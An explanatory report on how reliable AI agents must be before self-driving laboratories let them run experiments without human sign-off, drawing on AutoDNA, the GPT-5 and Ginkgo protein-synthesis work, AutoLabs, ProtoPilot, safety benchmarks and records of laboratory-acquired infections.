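# Reliability thresholds for AI agents that run laboratory experiments without human sign-off

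## What is handed over when an agent runs experiments without sign-off?

Robots have worked in laboratories since the 1980s, mostly repeating procedures that people had programmed step by step. A self-driving laboratory is a robotic laboratory in which software also chooses the next experiment based on earlier results. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) traces the design to Eve, a robot for early-stage drug discovery that chose its own next tests. In the newest laboratories, an agent makes that choice. An agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that plans steps and acts through software tools. Sign-off means that a person reads the agent's plan and approves it before any machine moves. Some laboratories have begun to skip this step. Whether they should depends on how often the agent makes mistakes that could hurt someone, and on how accurately people can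 estimate that rate.

AutoDNA, a molecular biology laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, is a recent example. Its builders described it in *Nature* on November 4, 2026. A user types a request in ordinary language, and software agents then search the literature, choose reagents, design a procedure, write the code that drives the instruments, run it, analyze the results and revise the procedure (江, 2026, *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世*, China Science Daily). In the most complex demonstration, the system encoded digital information as DNA sequences, made the strands, stored them, sequenced them and recovered the information accurately, which took 11,382 hardware operations.

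An earlier preprint, *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), describes a version of the storage cycle that needed 9,365 hardware steps and 162.9 hours on 25 instruments, or about one step a minute for almost a week. Each step was one call to an instrument function, such as setting the temperature of a thermal cycler (a machine that heats and cools samples on a schedule). Nobody could read and approve commands at that rate for long, so a laboratory of this kind has to put its human checks somewhere other than the individual command, or do without them.

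People did more at AutoDNA than the word "autonomous" suggests. The only human work the preprint mentions is restocking reagents during the storage cycle. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, found in the published paper that people also built and configured the laboratory, prepared the reagents, rescued the equipment after a few failures and interpreted some of the results. Restocking is routine and tells us little about reliability, but any fair count of AutoDNA's errors would have to include the rescues, because the system had failed and a person's judgment took over. The stakes were also low, since all the demonstrations used nucleic acids and none involved manipulating cells or animals.

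The paper still set off an argument about oversight. Turner quotes the synthetic biologist Julius Lucks, from *Nature*'s news coverage, as saying, "You set up this operation, and then you're not in the loop." Lucks wants a human in the loop because otherwise the person who started the work cannot keep track of it. Haibo Chen, a co-author of AutoDNA, responded that the laboratory would need a dedicated biosafety and biosecurity plan, with explicit points at which a person authorizes the work and a way to monitor and pause experiments under way. Chen's plan therefore keeps some human control, but the ability to pause an experiment addresses Lucks's concern only if someone is watching closely enough to use it. In the remarks Turner quotes, neither gives a figure for how reliable the agents would have to be before the person could step back.

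### From a request to a result

An experiment in a self-driving laboratory goes from a goal to a plan, then to instrument code, execution and data. AutoDNA's simplest demonstration in the 2025 preprint includes all of these stages. The user asked for a test for particular genetic sequences, with a fluorescence reading every five minutes and any sample above 3,000 counted as positive. A planning agent wrote a three-step plan to mix, incubate and measure. A second agent translated the plan into commands for the robotic arm, pipettes, thermal cycler and fluorometer, using a list of instrument functions with plain-language descriptions that it had compiled from the technical documentation. Without that list, it produced only pseudocode that no instrument could run. A third agent scheduled and ran the code, and the planner then used the readings to identify the positive samples.

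The agents decided several details that nobody had specified. The coding agent added a command to close the tube lids during incubation, which the plan had not mentioned. It also caught that its first draft left out a reagent transfer, which would have made the instruments heat and measure empty wells.

In a longer series of experiments on DNA synthesis, the agents switched the washing buffer, added a surfactant and raised the concentrations of the enzyme and other ingredients, and the yield of each synthesis step rose from 93 to 98 percent. They then tried a shorter reaction time but stopped when the yield slipped. When two users needed the same heater, the software rewrote one procedure to use a thermal cycler instead. A scientist or technician would once have made each of these decisions, and each changed what physically happened on the bench. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments*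 (Le Houx, 2026) uses this kind of decision to distinguish autonomy, which decides which tasks to execute, from automation, which executes predefined tasks, so a robotic sample changer that follows a fixed script has no autonomy, however fast it is.

Outside users or their agents operate a cloud laboratory's robots remotely, so whoever requests an experiment may be far from the room where it happens. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes how this works at Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company. A scientist submits an experiment and receives a cost estimate, and the lab runs the experiment once the scientist accepts. The customer can also be an AI agent, and one from OpenAI has already run more than 36,000 reactions on Ginkgo's equipment.

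People can still be involved in an experiment when they are not in the room. At the A-Lab in Berkeley, where robots make and test new materials overnight, a jammed rack or a spilled sample halts the work, and a graduate student gets an e-mail and a Slack alert. The alert goes out only if the system detects the problem. In a Shanghai trial that linked a research agent to real instruments, the software held back further commands whenever an instrument's condition looked abnormal. *AI4S走进真实实验室，上海打通自主实验关键一环* (上海科技, 2026) reports that people still did most of the weighing, mixing, filtering and carrying of samples between machines. Someone who handles every sample may well question an odd request even when no rule requires sign-off. That informal check, which no approval procedure records, disappears as robotic arms take over the carrying.

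### Where a person can approve

A person can sign off on an agent's experiments at four points, which differ mainly in what goes ahead without human review. A run is one experiment plan carried out from start to finish, and a campaign is a series of runs toward one objective.

| A person approves | What the person looks at | What goes ahead unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Each action | One command, before the instrument obeys it | Nothing, though the command's purpose may be hard to see |
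| Each run | The plan, and perhaps the code | Changes that the agent makes once the run has started |
| Each campaign | Limits on methods, materials and number of runs | Every individual plan inside the limits |
| Nothing | No plan or command in advance | Everything, until an alarm or a later review |

*Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposal for safety limits in self-driving laboratories, describes a control framework called Osprey that requires approval of each run. A person must approve the plan, which includes its resource needs and a safety assessment, before the software operates any hardware. Campaign approval is newer. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026), Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues describe a system they built in Toronto that uses it for chemical measurements. AutoDNA's demonstrations belong in the last row. Arrangements can also be mixed. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous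 Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) proposes that people set the goals and constraints and govern the high-consequence decisions, while agents coordinate the rest. This is close to Chen's proposal, and it shifts the difficulty to whoever, or whatever, decides which decisions carry high consequences.

Monitoring is easy to confuse with sign-off, but sign-off requires a person to approve each experiment before it runs, while monitoring only lets a person stop one. If the operator is tired, distracted or asleep, experiments that need sign-off wait, and monitored ones go ahead.

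The published scales of laboratory autonomy do not exactly match these four arrangements. Ginkgo's *What is an autonomous lab?* describes six levels. At Level 0 people do everything by hand. At Level 1 a scientist programs the robots to run a single protocol, and at Level 2 scientists program them to run dozens at once. The agent first appears at Level 3, where scientists write the experimental plan in ordinary language and the agent gets it running on the machines. At Level 4 people supply only a research direction or a key hypothesis, and the agent makes the plan and submits it without human intervention. Level 5 works the same way in a laboratory with more than 100 pieces of equipment, enough to handle most experiments in a field.

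Ginkgo's scale grades who does the work, whereas sign-off concerns who can stop it, but the move from Level 3 to Level 4 changes both. At Level 3, a scientist writes the plan and so in effect approves it, but nobody has to read the agent's translation of it into instrument commands. Level 4 also removes the human check on the plan. Level 5 removes no further approval, but it may matter more for safety than the small change in wording suggests, because the same unsupervised agent can use a far wider range of materials and machines.

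Other scales do build approval into their levels, so a level number should be read with its scale. In *Safe-SDL*, a person approves every step at Level 1, watches continuously at Level 2 and stands by at Level 3 while the system works alone inside fixed limits. In *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025), a person still authorizes key steps or resolves exceptions at Level 3. Le Houx, writing about large shared facilities such as neutron sources, puts the decisive threshold at Level 4, where an agent manages a whole campaign and a person keeps a veto. Before that point, the facility should have a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Le Houx judges Level 5, with no human intervention, an unacceptable risk at shared national facilities, given the cost of a failure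 and the variety of experiments that users bring.

### Accidents and deliberate misuse

*Nature* published a commentary by James Zou alongside the AutoDNA paper, and Turner quotes its central distinction: "Operational safety is not the same as biosecurity." Operational safety means running the laboratory without accidents, while biosecurity means stopping people from using it to do deliberate harm. For biosecurity, Zou mainly recommends screening proposed experiments before anyone runs them.

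Agent errors and malicious requests call for different checks. AutoDNA tests its instrument code in a simulation before running it, and Turner notes that this might catch an attempt to take a measurement before the sample is in the instrument. But the simulation could also pass a correct procedure for making something dangerous. A screen for malicious requests will let through a harmless request that the agent then carries out incorrectly.

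Error rates are more useful for judging the risk of accidents than the risk of deliberate misuse. King observes that nature does not try to deceive the experimenter, and the same is partly true of accidents. If an agent mishandles one run in a thousand of a certain kind, enough trials of that kind will reveal it. Someone with bad intentions looks for the one request that will get through, so a low failure rate across ordinary requests offers little protection. The reliability thresholds for unsupervised laboratory work are thresholds for accidents.

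The two problems overlap somewhat, because an agent can propose something hazardous without anyone intending it. *Safe-SDL* calls the difference between a command that is correctly written and one that is physically safe to carry out the "Syntax-to-Safety Gap". Screening the plan helps with unintended hazards too. Intent separates the two problems, whatever the material involved. If a mistaken command opens a container of a dangerous virus, that is a failure of biosafety, the protection of people and the environment from accidental exposure, even though the same virus would also worry a biosecurity officer.

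### The terms of a reliability claim

A hazard is anything that can cause harm, such as a flask of flammable solvent, a culture of a pathogen or a centrifuge at full speed. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be, so a better agent lowers the risk without changing the hazard.

Error rates are most useful when measured per run, because a run is what a laboratory approves or declines to approve. Rates per operation can mislead. AutoDNA's storage cycle takes 11,382 hardware operations. If an agent had a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting each operation wrong, and its mistakes were independent, it would make at least one mistake in about two cycles out of three.

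Most such mistakes would only waste time and reagents. A dangerous error is one that could injure someone, release a hazardous material or breach containment if nothing else stops it. An ordinary success rate does not distinguish between the two. Zhou Mo, who leads software development at the company behind the instrument system in the Shanghai trial, told 上海科技 that a success rate of 70 or 80 percent would not be good enough for robotic sample handling. That is a sensible requirement for a useful machine, but it does not address whether the failures spill a harmless liquid or an infectious one.

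Any figure for dangerous errors applies only to the work on which it was measured. An agent's operating envelope is the stated set of tasks, materials, instruments and conditions for which a laboratory has approved it. *Safe-SDL* borrows a similar idea, the operational design domain, from driverless cars and expresses it mathematically. The laboratory's state, *x*, includes its temperatures, pressures, positions and stocks of material. Each limit *i* is written as a function *c<sub>i</sub>(x)*, and the laboratory is inside its domain as long as *c<sub>i</sub>(x)* ≤ 0 for every *i*. For an oven with a ceiling of 200 °C, the function is the temperature in °C minus 200, which software can check many times a second. A limit such as "no live pathogens" is harder for software to check, because the answer may depend on whether a tube is labelled correctly.

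Some protections act only when something goes wrong, so a failure rate per run makes them look more reliable than they are. An interlock that cuts the power to an overheating oven, for example, may sit idle through thousands of runs. A better measure is its failure probability per demand, the chance that it fails when it is needed. The same measure suits part of an agent's job. If the agent is supposed to halt when a tube breaks, its failure rate at that task should be calculated only from the times a tube broke.

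A clean test record shows only that an agent's true error rate is probably below some limit, called a confidence bound, which falls as error-free trials accumulate. *Safe-SDL* suggests that a laboratory should move from constant monitoring to working alone within limits after, typically, hundreds of operations without incident. That many operations would probably expose an agent that makes a dangerous error once in 50 operations, but an agent that does so once in 10,000 would have about a 95% chance of completing 500 operations without incident.

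## What goes wrong when agents run experiments, and how often?

Sorting errors by their worst credible result is more useful than reporting an ordinary success rate, which does not separate dangerous errors from harmless ones. *Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* (2024) describes potential accidents ranging from near-misses to catastrophic failures, and five severity classes cover most of that range.

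| Severity class | Example of an agent's error | If people notice promptly | If they notice late or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Wasted run | It leaves out a reagent | They repeat the run | The agent plans its next runs around a failure it has misread |
| 2. Damaged instrument | It drives a robotic arm into a closed lid | They repair the arm | The bent arm spills or misplaces samples in later runs |
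| 3. False result | It swaps two samples | They discard the data | Others act on the result, sometimes in ways they cannot reverse |
| 4. Exposure of staff | It sends an infectious sample to an open bench | They seal the sample before anyone opens it | Someone falls ill without knowing why |
| 5. Harm outside the laboratory | It sends live infectious material out with ordinary waste | They recover the waste before it leaves the building | The infection may spread, and nobody can undo that |

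An error's class depends on what could have happened, so an infectious sample on the wrong bench is a Class 4 error even if someone seals it in time. Classes 4 and 5 are the dangerous errors. A false result ranks above a damaged instrument because a plausible wrong number is harder to notice than physical damage and can affect later experiments. A false result about whether a disinfectant worked is a Class 3 error that can lead directly to a Class 4 error.

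Most errors can be reversed for a while, but silent failures may go unnoticed until it is too late. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* lists silent failures, drift, contamination and sample mix-ups among the things that can invalidate a sound biological plan. In chemistry, *Molecular LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how an error in a written decision can carry through into a calculation or a physical experiment. Some of these errors stop the work by themselves. For example, chemistry software may be unable to read a molecule's text code if the agent leaves a bracket unbalanced. Automatic format checks catch errors like this but miss silent ones, such as a correctly written code for the wrong molecule.

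Errors in biosafety planning often give no sign that anything is wrong. Laboratories handle microbes at one of four biosafety levels, each with more barriers than the one below. An agent might assign work to too low a level because it confused a pathogen with a weakened laboratory strain that has a similar name. It might also make mistakes with inactivation, which kills a microbe so that people can safely take the sample out of containment. For example, it might plan to move the sample before the treatment has finished, or choose a treatment validated only for a smaller volume. Every command in such a plan could be valid, and the robotic arm would carry the tube exactly where the plan specified, so no instrument would raise an alarm.

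### Two flawed plates in 480

One of the few published error counts from real equipment comes from OpenAI's work with Ginkgo. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (Smith, Wong and colleagues) describes a six-month search for a cheaper recipe for cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in an extract of broken-up bacteria instead of in living cells. In each round, GPT-5 chose the mixtures based on earlier results, and Ginkgo's robots in Boston made and measured them. After six rounds, the test protein cost $422 a gram, 40 percent less than the best earlier result.

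GPT-5 designed one plate at a time. Each plate had 384 wells and tested 78 mixtures in four copies each, alongside standards and controls. The robots executed each design as a unit, so a plate is close to a single run for the purpose of setting reliability thresholds.

Before a design reached the robots, it had to pass a software check against a schema, a formal description of a valid plate that the team wrote with the Python library Pydantic. The schema covered the plate's layout, its controls, the number of copies of each mixture, the reagents in stock and the volumes the instruments could dispense. Because some designs failed, GPT-5 produced twice as many as the team needed, and the team chose among those that passed. In two rounds it chose without scoring them. In the others, either a language model critiqued the designs or the team graded GPT-5's reasoning against a rubric written by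 experts.

Of the 480 plates that the robots executed in these rounds, two had fundamental design flaws, which the team discovered only afterwards. On one plate, every well should have received 2 microliters of a concentrated buffer within a total of 20. GPT-5 tried to override the buffer volume to fit in other ingredients while keeping the planned total within the limit, but the wells ended up with more than 20 microliters. The team added a rule to the schema to prevent this. On a later plate, GPT-5 wrote code to convert nanoliters to microliters that divided by a million instead of a thousand, so the wells contained only glucose and ribose and produced no protein.

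Both errors belong in Class 1, in large part because of the materials involved. The same error in the dose of a disinfectant could leave a pathogen alive.

The rate of 2 in 480, or about 0.4 percent, is for GPT-5 and the schema together, and it excludes designs that the schema rejected. If doubling the number of designs was enough to fill each round, the schema could have rejected up to half of them. A laboratory that used the same model with a weaker filter should expect more flawed runs, but it couldn't use this figure to estimate how many more.

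The count also includes only the flaws that people found. A plate that makes no protein is easy to notice, but if GPT-5 had halved one ingredient by mistake, the result would have looked like one more poor recipe among more than 29,000. Early in the project, copies of the same mixture on one plate often varied by more than 40 percent, a problem that GPT-5 pointed out in its laboratory notes. Ginkgo's staff tested the stock solutions by hand and changed several, which reduced the typical variation to 17 percent, but variation of that size can still hide a modest mistake.

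GPT-5 decided only what went into each well, while Ginkgo's staff wrote all the protocols that controlled the instruments. The team divided the work this way so that GPT-5 would focus on biology rather than debugging robots. Staff also prepared the reagents and loaded and unloaded the machines. The experiment therefore gives an error rate for design within narrow limits, but none for instrument commands. Because it recorded only two design errors, the true rate could be about three times as high.

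### When the agent writes the procedure

In *AutoLabs*, Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues (2026) describe an agent system at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, that turns requests in ordinary language into procedures for Big Kahuna, a commercial robot that dispenses, heats and stirs chemicals in racks of vials. They compared 20 configurations, which differed in the language model, the number of cooperating agents, the calculation tools and the way the system checked its own work. Each configuration attempted each of five experiments ten times. The easiest experiment was preparing a set of calibration samples, and the hardest was a series of timed reactions across two racks. Whenever the agent asked a question, a script replied, "Please use your best judgment and proceed," which put it in much the same position as an agent working without sign-off.

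The team compared the agent's steps with an expert's using the F1 score, which combines two proportions. Precision, *P*, is the share of the agent's steps that also appear in the expert's procedure. Recall, *R*, is the share of the expert's steps that the agent included. The score is

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

and it reached more than 0.89 on difficult experiments with two racks. If precision and recall were both 0.89, the agent would leave out about two steps of a 21-step procedure, the longest in the test, and add about two that did not belong.

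Whether that is acceptable depends on which steps they are. Many of the extra steps were harmless, such as adding water in several portions instead of one. But the agents also repeatedly left out heating, stirring and capping steps. The F1 score counts an omitted cap the same as an omitted stir, even when the missing cap is dangerous. One of the experiments heated mixtures containing methanol to 80 °C, above methanol's boiling point of about 65 °C. Omitting a cap there could release toxic, flammable vapor near staff, which would be a Class 4 error unless something else contained the vapor.

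F1 also does not measure quantities, so the team scored those separately. Configurations without a reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem before answering) treated a 1 percent solution as the pure ingredient. Reasoning models reduced errors in chemical amounts by more than 85 percent on complex tasks. Tools did not always help. For example, one function could work out the strength of a 28 percent ammonia solution from its name, but the agent passed it only the word "ammonia" and got the wrong concentration.

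The agents were much better at following written instructions than at adding steps the writer had taken for granted. They left out a required step, cooling to 25 °C, about half the time when the experiment's description did not mention it, and almost never when it did. A technician would probably know to let a hot rack cool before someone reaches for it, and so might never think to write the step down.

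Working with a robotics engineer improved most of the scores, but the engineer also missed some errors, including omitted stirring commands and caps assigned to the wrong rack. An earlier preprint, *AutoLabs* (Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues, 2025), gives the engineer's fuller account. In the timed experiment, the agent inserted a delay that made its timers useless. It removed the delay when asked, but still left out mixing steps and did not cool the rack at the end.

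AutoLabs's success rate depends on which stage is measured. PNNL's *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments* (2026) reports that the agent successfully translated all five experiments into steps for the robot. Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *Inside AutoLabs*, reports that the instruction files for four experiments loaded every time, the fifth had "occasional issues", and the robot fully executed two of the five. Most of AutoLabs's numbers therefore describe errors in planned steps, which had no physical consequences. The numbers also come from GPT-4o and o3-mini, models far behind those of late 2026, so the kinds of error are probably a better guide to current agents than the rates.

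ProtoPilot, a newer system from Shanghai AI Laboratory and the company Genoria AI, has a much higher pass rate on a different test. In *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols*, Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave it 294 tasks in molecular and synthetic biology. To pass, the robot code for each task had to be valid Python, match the quantities in the written procedure, and run through the instrument maker's software without errors such as two items in one slot or a volume outside the pipette's range. ProtoPilot's code passed on 96.6 percent of the tasks, compared with 35 percent for the best general-purpose language model.

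The team then tried 34 held-out tasks on each of four makes of robot. Pass rates ranged from 85.3 to 91.2 percent, so the failure rate rose from about 3 percent to between 9 and 15 percent. With 34 tasks per robot, each failure moves the rate by about three percentage points, so the exact ranking of the robots means little. But the overall rise in failures is a reason to treat a new instrument or a new set of tasks as a change of operating envelope, and to test the agent again.

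A program that fails these checks is a less serious error because it stops before anything moves. Programs that pass but are still wrong are more worrying. Jiang and colleagues scored the code for safety, and ProtoPilot got 94.8 percent for machine safety and 87.8 percent for biological safety. These scores are parts of a wider score for code quality, so the second figure does not mean that 12 programs in 100 would have endangered someone. The lower biological score is still notable because a laboratory's software can check for a collision far more easily than for an infection.

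ProtoPilot did well in physical tests of routine work. Bacteria grew in all 96 wells that the robot inoculated, and the system produced 15 of 16 planned mutants. In a longer DNA assembly experiment, however, bacteria grew on a control plate that should have stayed empty. ProtoPilot attributed this to inactive antibiotic and too much liquid on the plates. It rewrote the procedure to use fresh plates and less liquid, and the second attempt worked. No check on the code could have found inactive antibiotic. The control plate revealed the problem, and an agent that runs unsupervised needs such controls for its safety steps as well as its science. In the more complex experiments, users also answered the system's questions about materials and equipment and confirmed the plan before it generated the robot code.

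### Recognizing hazards

The tests so far mostly check whether a procedure is correct, while LabSafety Bench tests whether a model recognizes what could hurt someone. It has 765 multiple-choice questions based on US workplace safety rules and 3,128 open-ended questions about 404 realistic laboratory scenarios. The open-ended questions require a model to identify hazards or predict what would happen after an unsafe action. None of the 19 models in the published results scored above 70 percent on identifying hazards, even though the proprietary models did well on the multiple-choice questions.

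The score shows that asking the model to list the dangers in its own plan is a weak safeguard, because the list will miss some of them. It does not mean that the model would cause an accident in 30 percent of runs, since many hazards never lead to harm and a laboratory has other protections. Stronger models have appeared since that test, so current ones may score above 70 percent.

*LABSHIELD* (2026) comes closer to real laboratory work. It tests how well models recognize hazards and make safe decisions from the laboratory operator's point of view, across several tiers of risk. Laboratory hazards can be hard to see, as with transparent glassware, and the consequences are typically irreversible. A model that knows the safety rule for broken glass can still fail to notice it. But *LABSHIELD* still measures decisions in a test, and a laboratory considering unsupervised runs would need to know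 how often its own agent makes wrong decisions with real materials.

### Reliability as something separate from success

Success rates also don't show whether an agent behaves the same way from day to day. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton, 2026) draws on aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries to measure reliability separately, using twelve metrics across four dimensions. Consistency is whether the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task. Robustness is whether it copes when the instructions or tools change slightly. Predictability is whether its confidence matches its results. Safety is how often it breaks set rules, and how badly.

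For outcome consistency, the agent attempts each of *T* tasks several times. If *p<sub>t</sub>* is the share of attempts at task *t* that succeed, then

*C*<sub>out</sub> = (1/*T*) Σ (2*p<sub>t</sub>* − 1)²

where the sum runs over all the tasks. An agent that succeeds five times out of five scores 1 on that task. Four successes out of five give 0.36, and three give 0.04. An agent that fails every time also scores 1, because the metric is meant to measure repeatability apart from ability. That is less odd than it sounds. A laboratory will find an error that occurs on every attempt in its first trial, whereas an error that occurs on one attempt in a hundred may first appear after people have stopped watching.

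The team measures robustness by dividing the agent's accuracy under altered conditions by its ordinary accuracy, and caps the result at 1. The alterations include tool failures, renamed data fields and reworded requests. The overall predictability score is 1 minus the average squared gap between the agent's confidence and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. When an agent fails a task, the squared gap is 0.81 if it was 90 percent confident and 0.01 if it was 10 percent confident. The predictability score matters for laboratories that want an agent to call a person when it is unsure.

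The safety score multiplies how often the agent breaks a rule by how serious the violations are:

*R*<sub>saf</sub> = 1 − P(violation) × E[severity | violation]

The second factor is the average severity of the violations, where low severity counts as 0.25, medium as 0.5 and high as 1. Rabanser and colleagues average the other three dimensions into one reliability score but report safety separately, as a hard constraint, because an average would hide rare disasters. If safety were one of four equal parts, a fall in its score from 1.00 to 0.90 would lower the total by only 0.025, and a small gain in consistency could cancel it.

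The same problem remains within the safety score. An agent that commits low-severity violations in 4 percent of its tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that commits high-severity violations in 1 percent. The weights may be reasonable for customer service, where a serious violation might be a wrong refund. In a laboratory, the worst possible error would count only four times as much as a minor one, although releasing a pathogen is far more than four times as bad as wasting a plate. A laboratory would do better to set a separate limit for each severity class, so that a good record in one class can't offset a bad record in another.

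The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The models attempted 165 research and reasoning tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, five times each. The airline set originally had 50 tasks, but an earlier study found errors in 24 of them, such as wrong answer keys. Removing those tasks made the agents look more accurate and better calibrated. A laboratory that builds its own test would need to check its answer key as carefully as it checks the agent.

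Over those two years, accuracy rose considerably but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and almost none on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low for every model, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The agents mostly handled broken tools, but many still did worse when someone reworded a request. Their confidence matched their average success rate better than before. However, a rule that lets an agent proceed whenever it is confident would depend on the agent's ability to tell which of its answers are wrong. On GAIA, agents did not get noticeably better at this, and some of the newest models got worse.

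The agents were also better at choosing the same kinds of action than at putting them in the same order. In some experiments the order hardly matters. In one synthesis, AutoLabs added water and ammonia last, whereas the expert had added them first, and its builders judged both orders valid. But order matters when a sample has to be inactivated before it is moved out of containment, and an agent could choose both of those actions correctly and still reverse them.

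The safety results were more encouraging, since recent models broke the rules much less often than older ones and serious violations were rare. The most common violations were wrong charges or refunds. However, a language model judged the violations, which introduces errors, and 26 airline tasks are too few to reveal rare failures. None of the tasks involved a laboratory. Rabanser and colleagues recommend that reliability requirements rise with autonomy. They note that an agent that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable on its own.

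### From failed tasks to dangerous errors

Developers and evaluators also describe agents by their time horizon, which is the length of task an agent completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. This is a good way to track growing ability but a poor guide to safety. An agent fails half the tasks at its horizon, and the measure does not distinguish harmless failures from disastrous ones or show how much shorter a task must be before the agent fails only once in 10,000 attempts. A longer horizon may even raise the risk if laboratories respond by giving agents longer runs with fewer checks.

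A laboratory can estimate an agent's rate of dangerous errors by multiplying its task failure rate by the share of errors that are dangerous. For example, if an agent made errors at the rate seen at Ginkgo, one flawed run in 240, and one error in 20 was dangerous, it would make a dangerous error about once in 4,800 runs. The one in 20 is invented, and none of these studies measured the actual share. At Ginkgo it was probably close to zero, since the wells held sugars, salts and bacterial extract. It could be much higher in a laboratory that handles live pathogens, even if the same agent made the same errors.

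The share is also hard to estimate from ordinary results, because many safety steps have no effect on the data. An experiment usually looks wrong if the agent forgets an ingredient, but if it forgets to cool a rack or moves a sample out of containment too early, the measurements may still be perfect and the run will count as a success. To find these errors, someone has to compare each plan and log with a list of required safety steps, whether or not the experiment worked. The count should include plans that a filter rejected, because those show how often the agent would have made the error in a laboratory without the filter.

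## How safe are human-run laboratories, and what does sign-off catch?

An agent's error rate is hard to judge without knowing how often people make comparable mistakes. People still plan and run most hazardous laboratory work, and they provide the sign-off that an unsupervised agent would lack. Both the work and the sign-off can fail, and laboratories have kept poor records of how often they do.

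### Infections and exposures

*Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) draws on journals, incident databases and online reports. It reports 309 people who caught an infection in a laboratory, eight of whom died, and 16 incidents in which a pathogen escaped containment. Procedural errors, such as mishandling a specimen or choosing the wrong protective equipment, caused 69 percent of the infections. Needlesticks caused 7 percent.

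Some of the escapes involved failed inactivation, the kind of planning error that sets off no alarm. US Department of Defense laboratories shipped live anthrax because their treatment had not killed all of it. At a vaccine plant in Lanzhou, China, staff used expired disinfectant, and 10,528 people caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease that usually spreads from livestock. That is about 34 times the total number of laboratory infections in the review, so the average accident is a poor guide to how many people the worst one can infect.

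*Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, 2025), a later review by some of the same researchers, counted many more cases, with 712 infections between 2000 and 2024. Three extra years probably don't explain most of the increase, so the total seems to depend heavily on where researchers look. Neither total can be converted into a rate, because nobody knows how many experiments the world's laboratories ran. Blacksell and colleagues also warn that serious cases are more likely to be published, and that doctors may mistake a laboratory infection for one caught in the community.

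Canada has better data because its licensed laboratories must report exposures even if nobody falls ill. Tran, Gauthier and colleagues (2025), in *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024*, confirmed 71 incidents that affected 132 people. There were 1,052 active licences, so the rate was 67.5 incidents per 1,000 licences. But a licence could cover a handful of people or a large hospital department, and the government does not collect data on workforce size. Public health laboratories had 262 incidents per 1,000 licences in 2024, while private companies had averaged 11.5 over the previous eight years. The data don't show whether the companies are safer, do less work per licence or report fewer of their incidents.

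Few laboratory exposures lead to illness. Tran, Abalos and colleagues (2026), in *Affected Persons in Laboratory Exposures to Human Pathogens and Toxins in Canada*, found that 36 of the 1,058 people affected from 2016 to 2024, or 3.4 percent, had a confirmed or suspected infection. The route of exposure was unknown for 31 percent of the infected people, compared with 10 percent of the others. A third of the infected people saw an occupational health service within a week, compared with 62 percent of the others. One plausible explanation is that some of the infected people did not know about the exposure until they felt ill, which would mean that human-run laboratories also have failures that nobody notices at the time.

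The Federal Select Agent Program regulates the most dangerous pathogens and toxins in the United States, which are called "select agents." According to the program, 8,902 people had approval to work with these materials at the end of 2024, and laboratories reported 273 releases that year. Of those reports, 190 came from unregistered laboratories, such as hospital laboratories that found a dangerous organism in a patient's sample, so dividing releases by approved people would give a misleading rate. Registered laboratories provided medical follow-up to 69 exposed people, or roughly one for every 130 people with approval. None of the 2024 releases caused illness, but one exposure recorded in 2023 did.

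This rate is per person rather than per experiment. If each approved person carried out 20 experiments a year, there would be one such exposure in about 2,600 experiments; at 200 a year, there would be one in about 26,000. The program does not publish the number of experiments, so the human rate per experiment is uncertain by at least a factor of ten. The rate also counts only errors that got past every other protection. If a technician opens an infectious sample on the wrong bench but notices before anyone breathes it in, that dangerous error may never appear in these statistics.

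A safety record also depends on which cases it counts. The program reports no deaths from select agents among workers in regulated laboratories since it began in 2003. In 2009, a US researcher died after a laboratory exposure to the plague bacterium, a select agent, but the regulations exempted the weakened strain the researcher had worked with. A laboratory that reports a clean record for its AI agent should also state which runs it left out.

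Clinical laboratories, which test samples from patients, can count their work more easily. For *Errors in a Stat Laboratory*, Carraro and Plebani (2007) asked hospital staff to report any doubtful result for three months and then investigated the reports. They confirmed 160 errors in 51,746 analyses, or 0.31 percent, and 62 percent of the errors happened before the analysis, for example when someone collected or labelled the sample. The 0.31 percent rate is not directly comparable to the 0.4 percent of flawed plates in OpenAI's work with Ginkgo, because a plate held hundreds of reactions and a clinical analysis is one test. Most of the clinical errors were Class 3 errors, since they produced a wrong or late result rather than an exposure.

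### Estimating human error

Where nobody has counted errors, engineers often estimate them with human reliability analysis. They break a job into tasks and give each task a human error probability, the chance that a person gets it wrong on one attempt. They adjust each probability for the working conditions and combine the probabilities across tasks. The best-known method, THERP, comes from *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980). Its numbers draw on reactor control rooms, weapons manufacturing, chemical processing and expert judgment.

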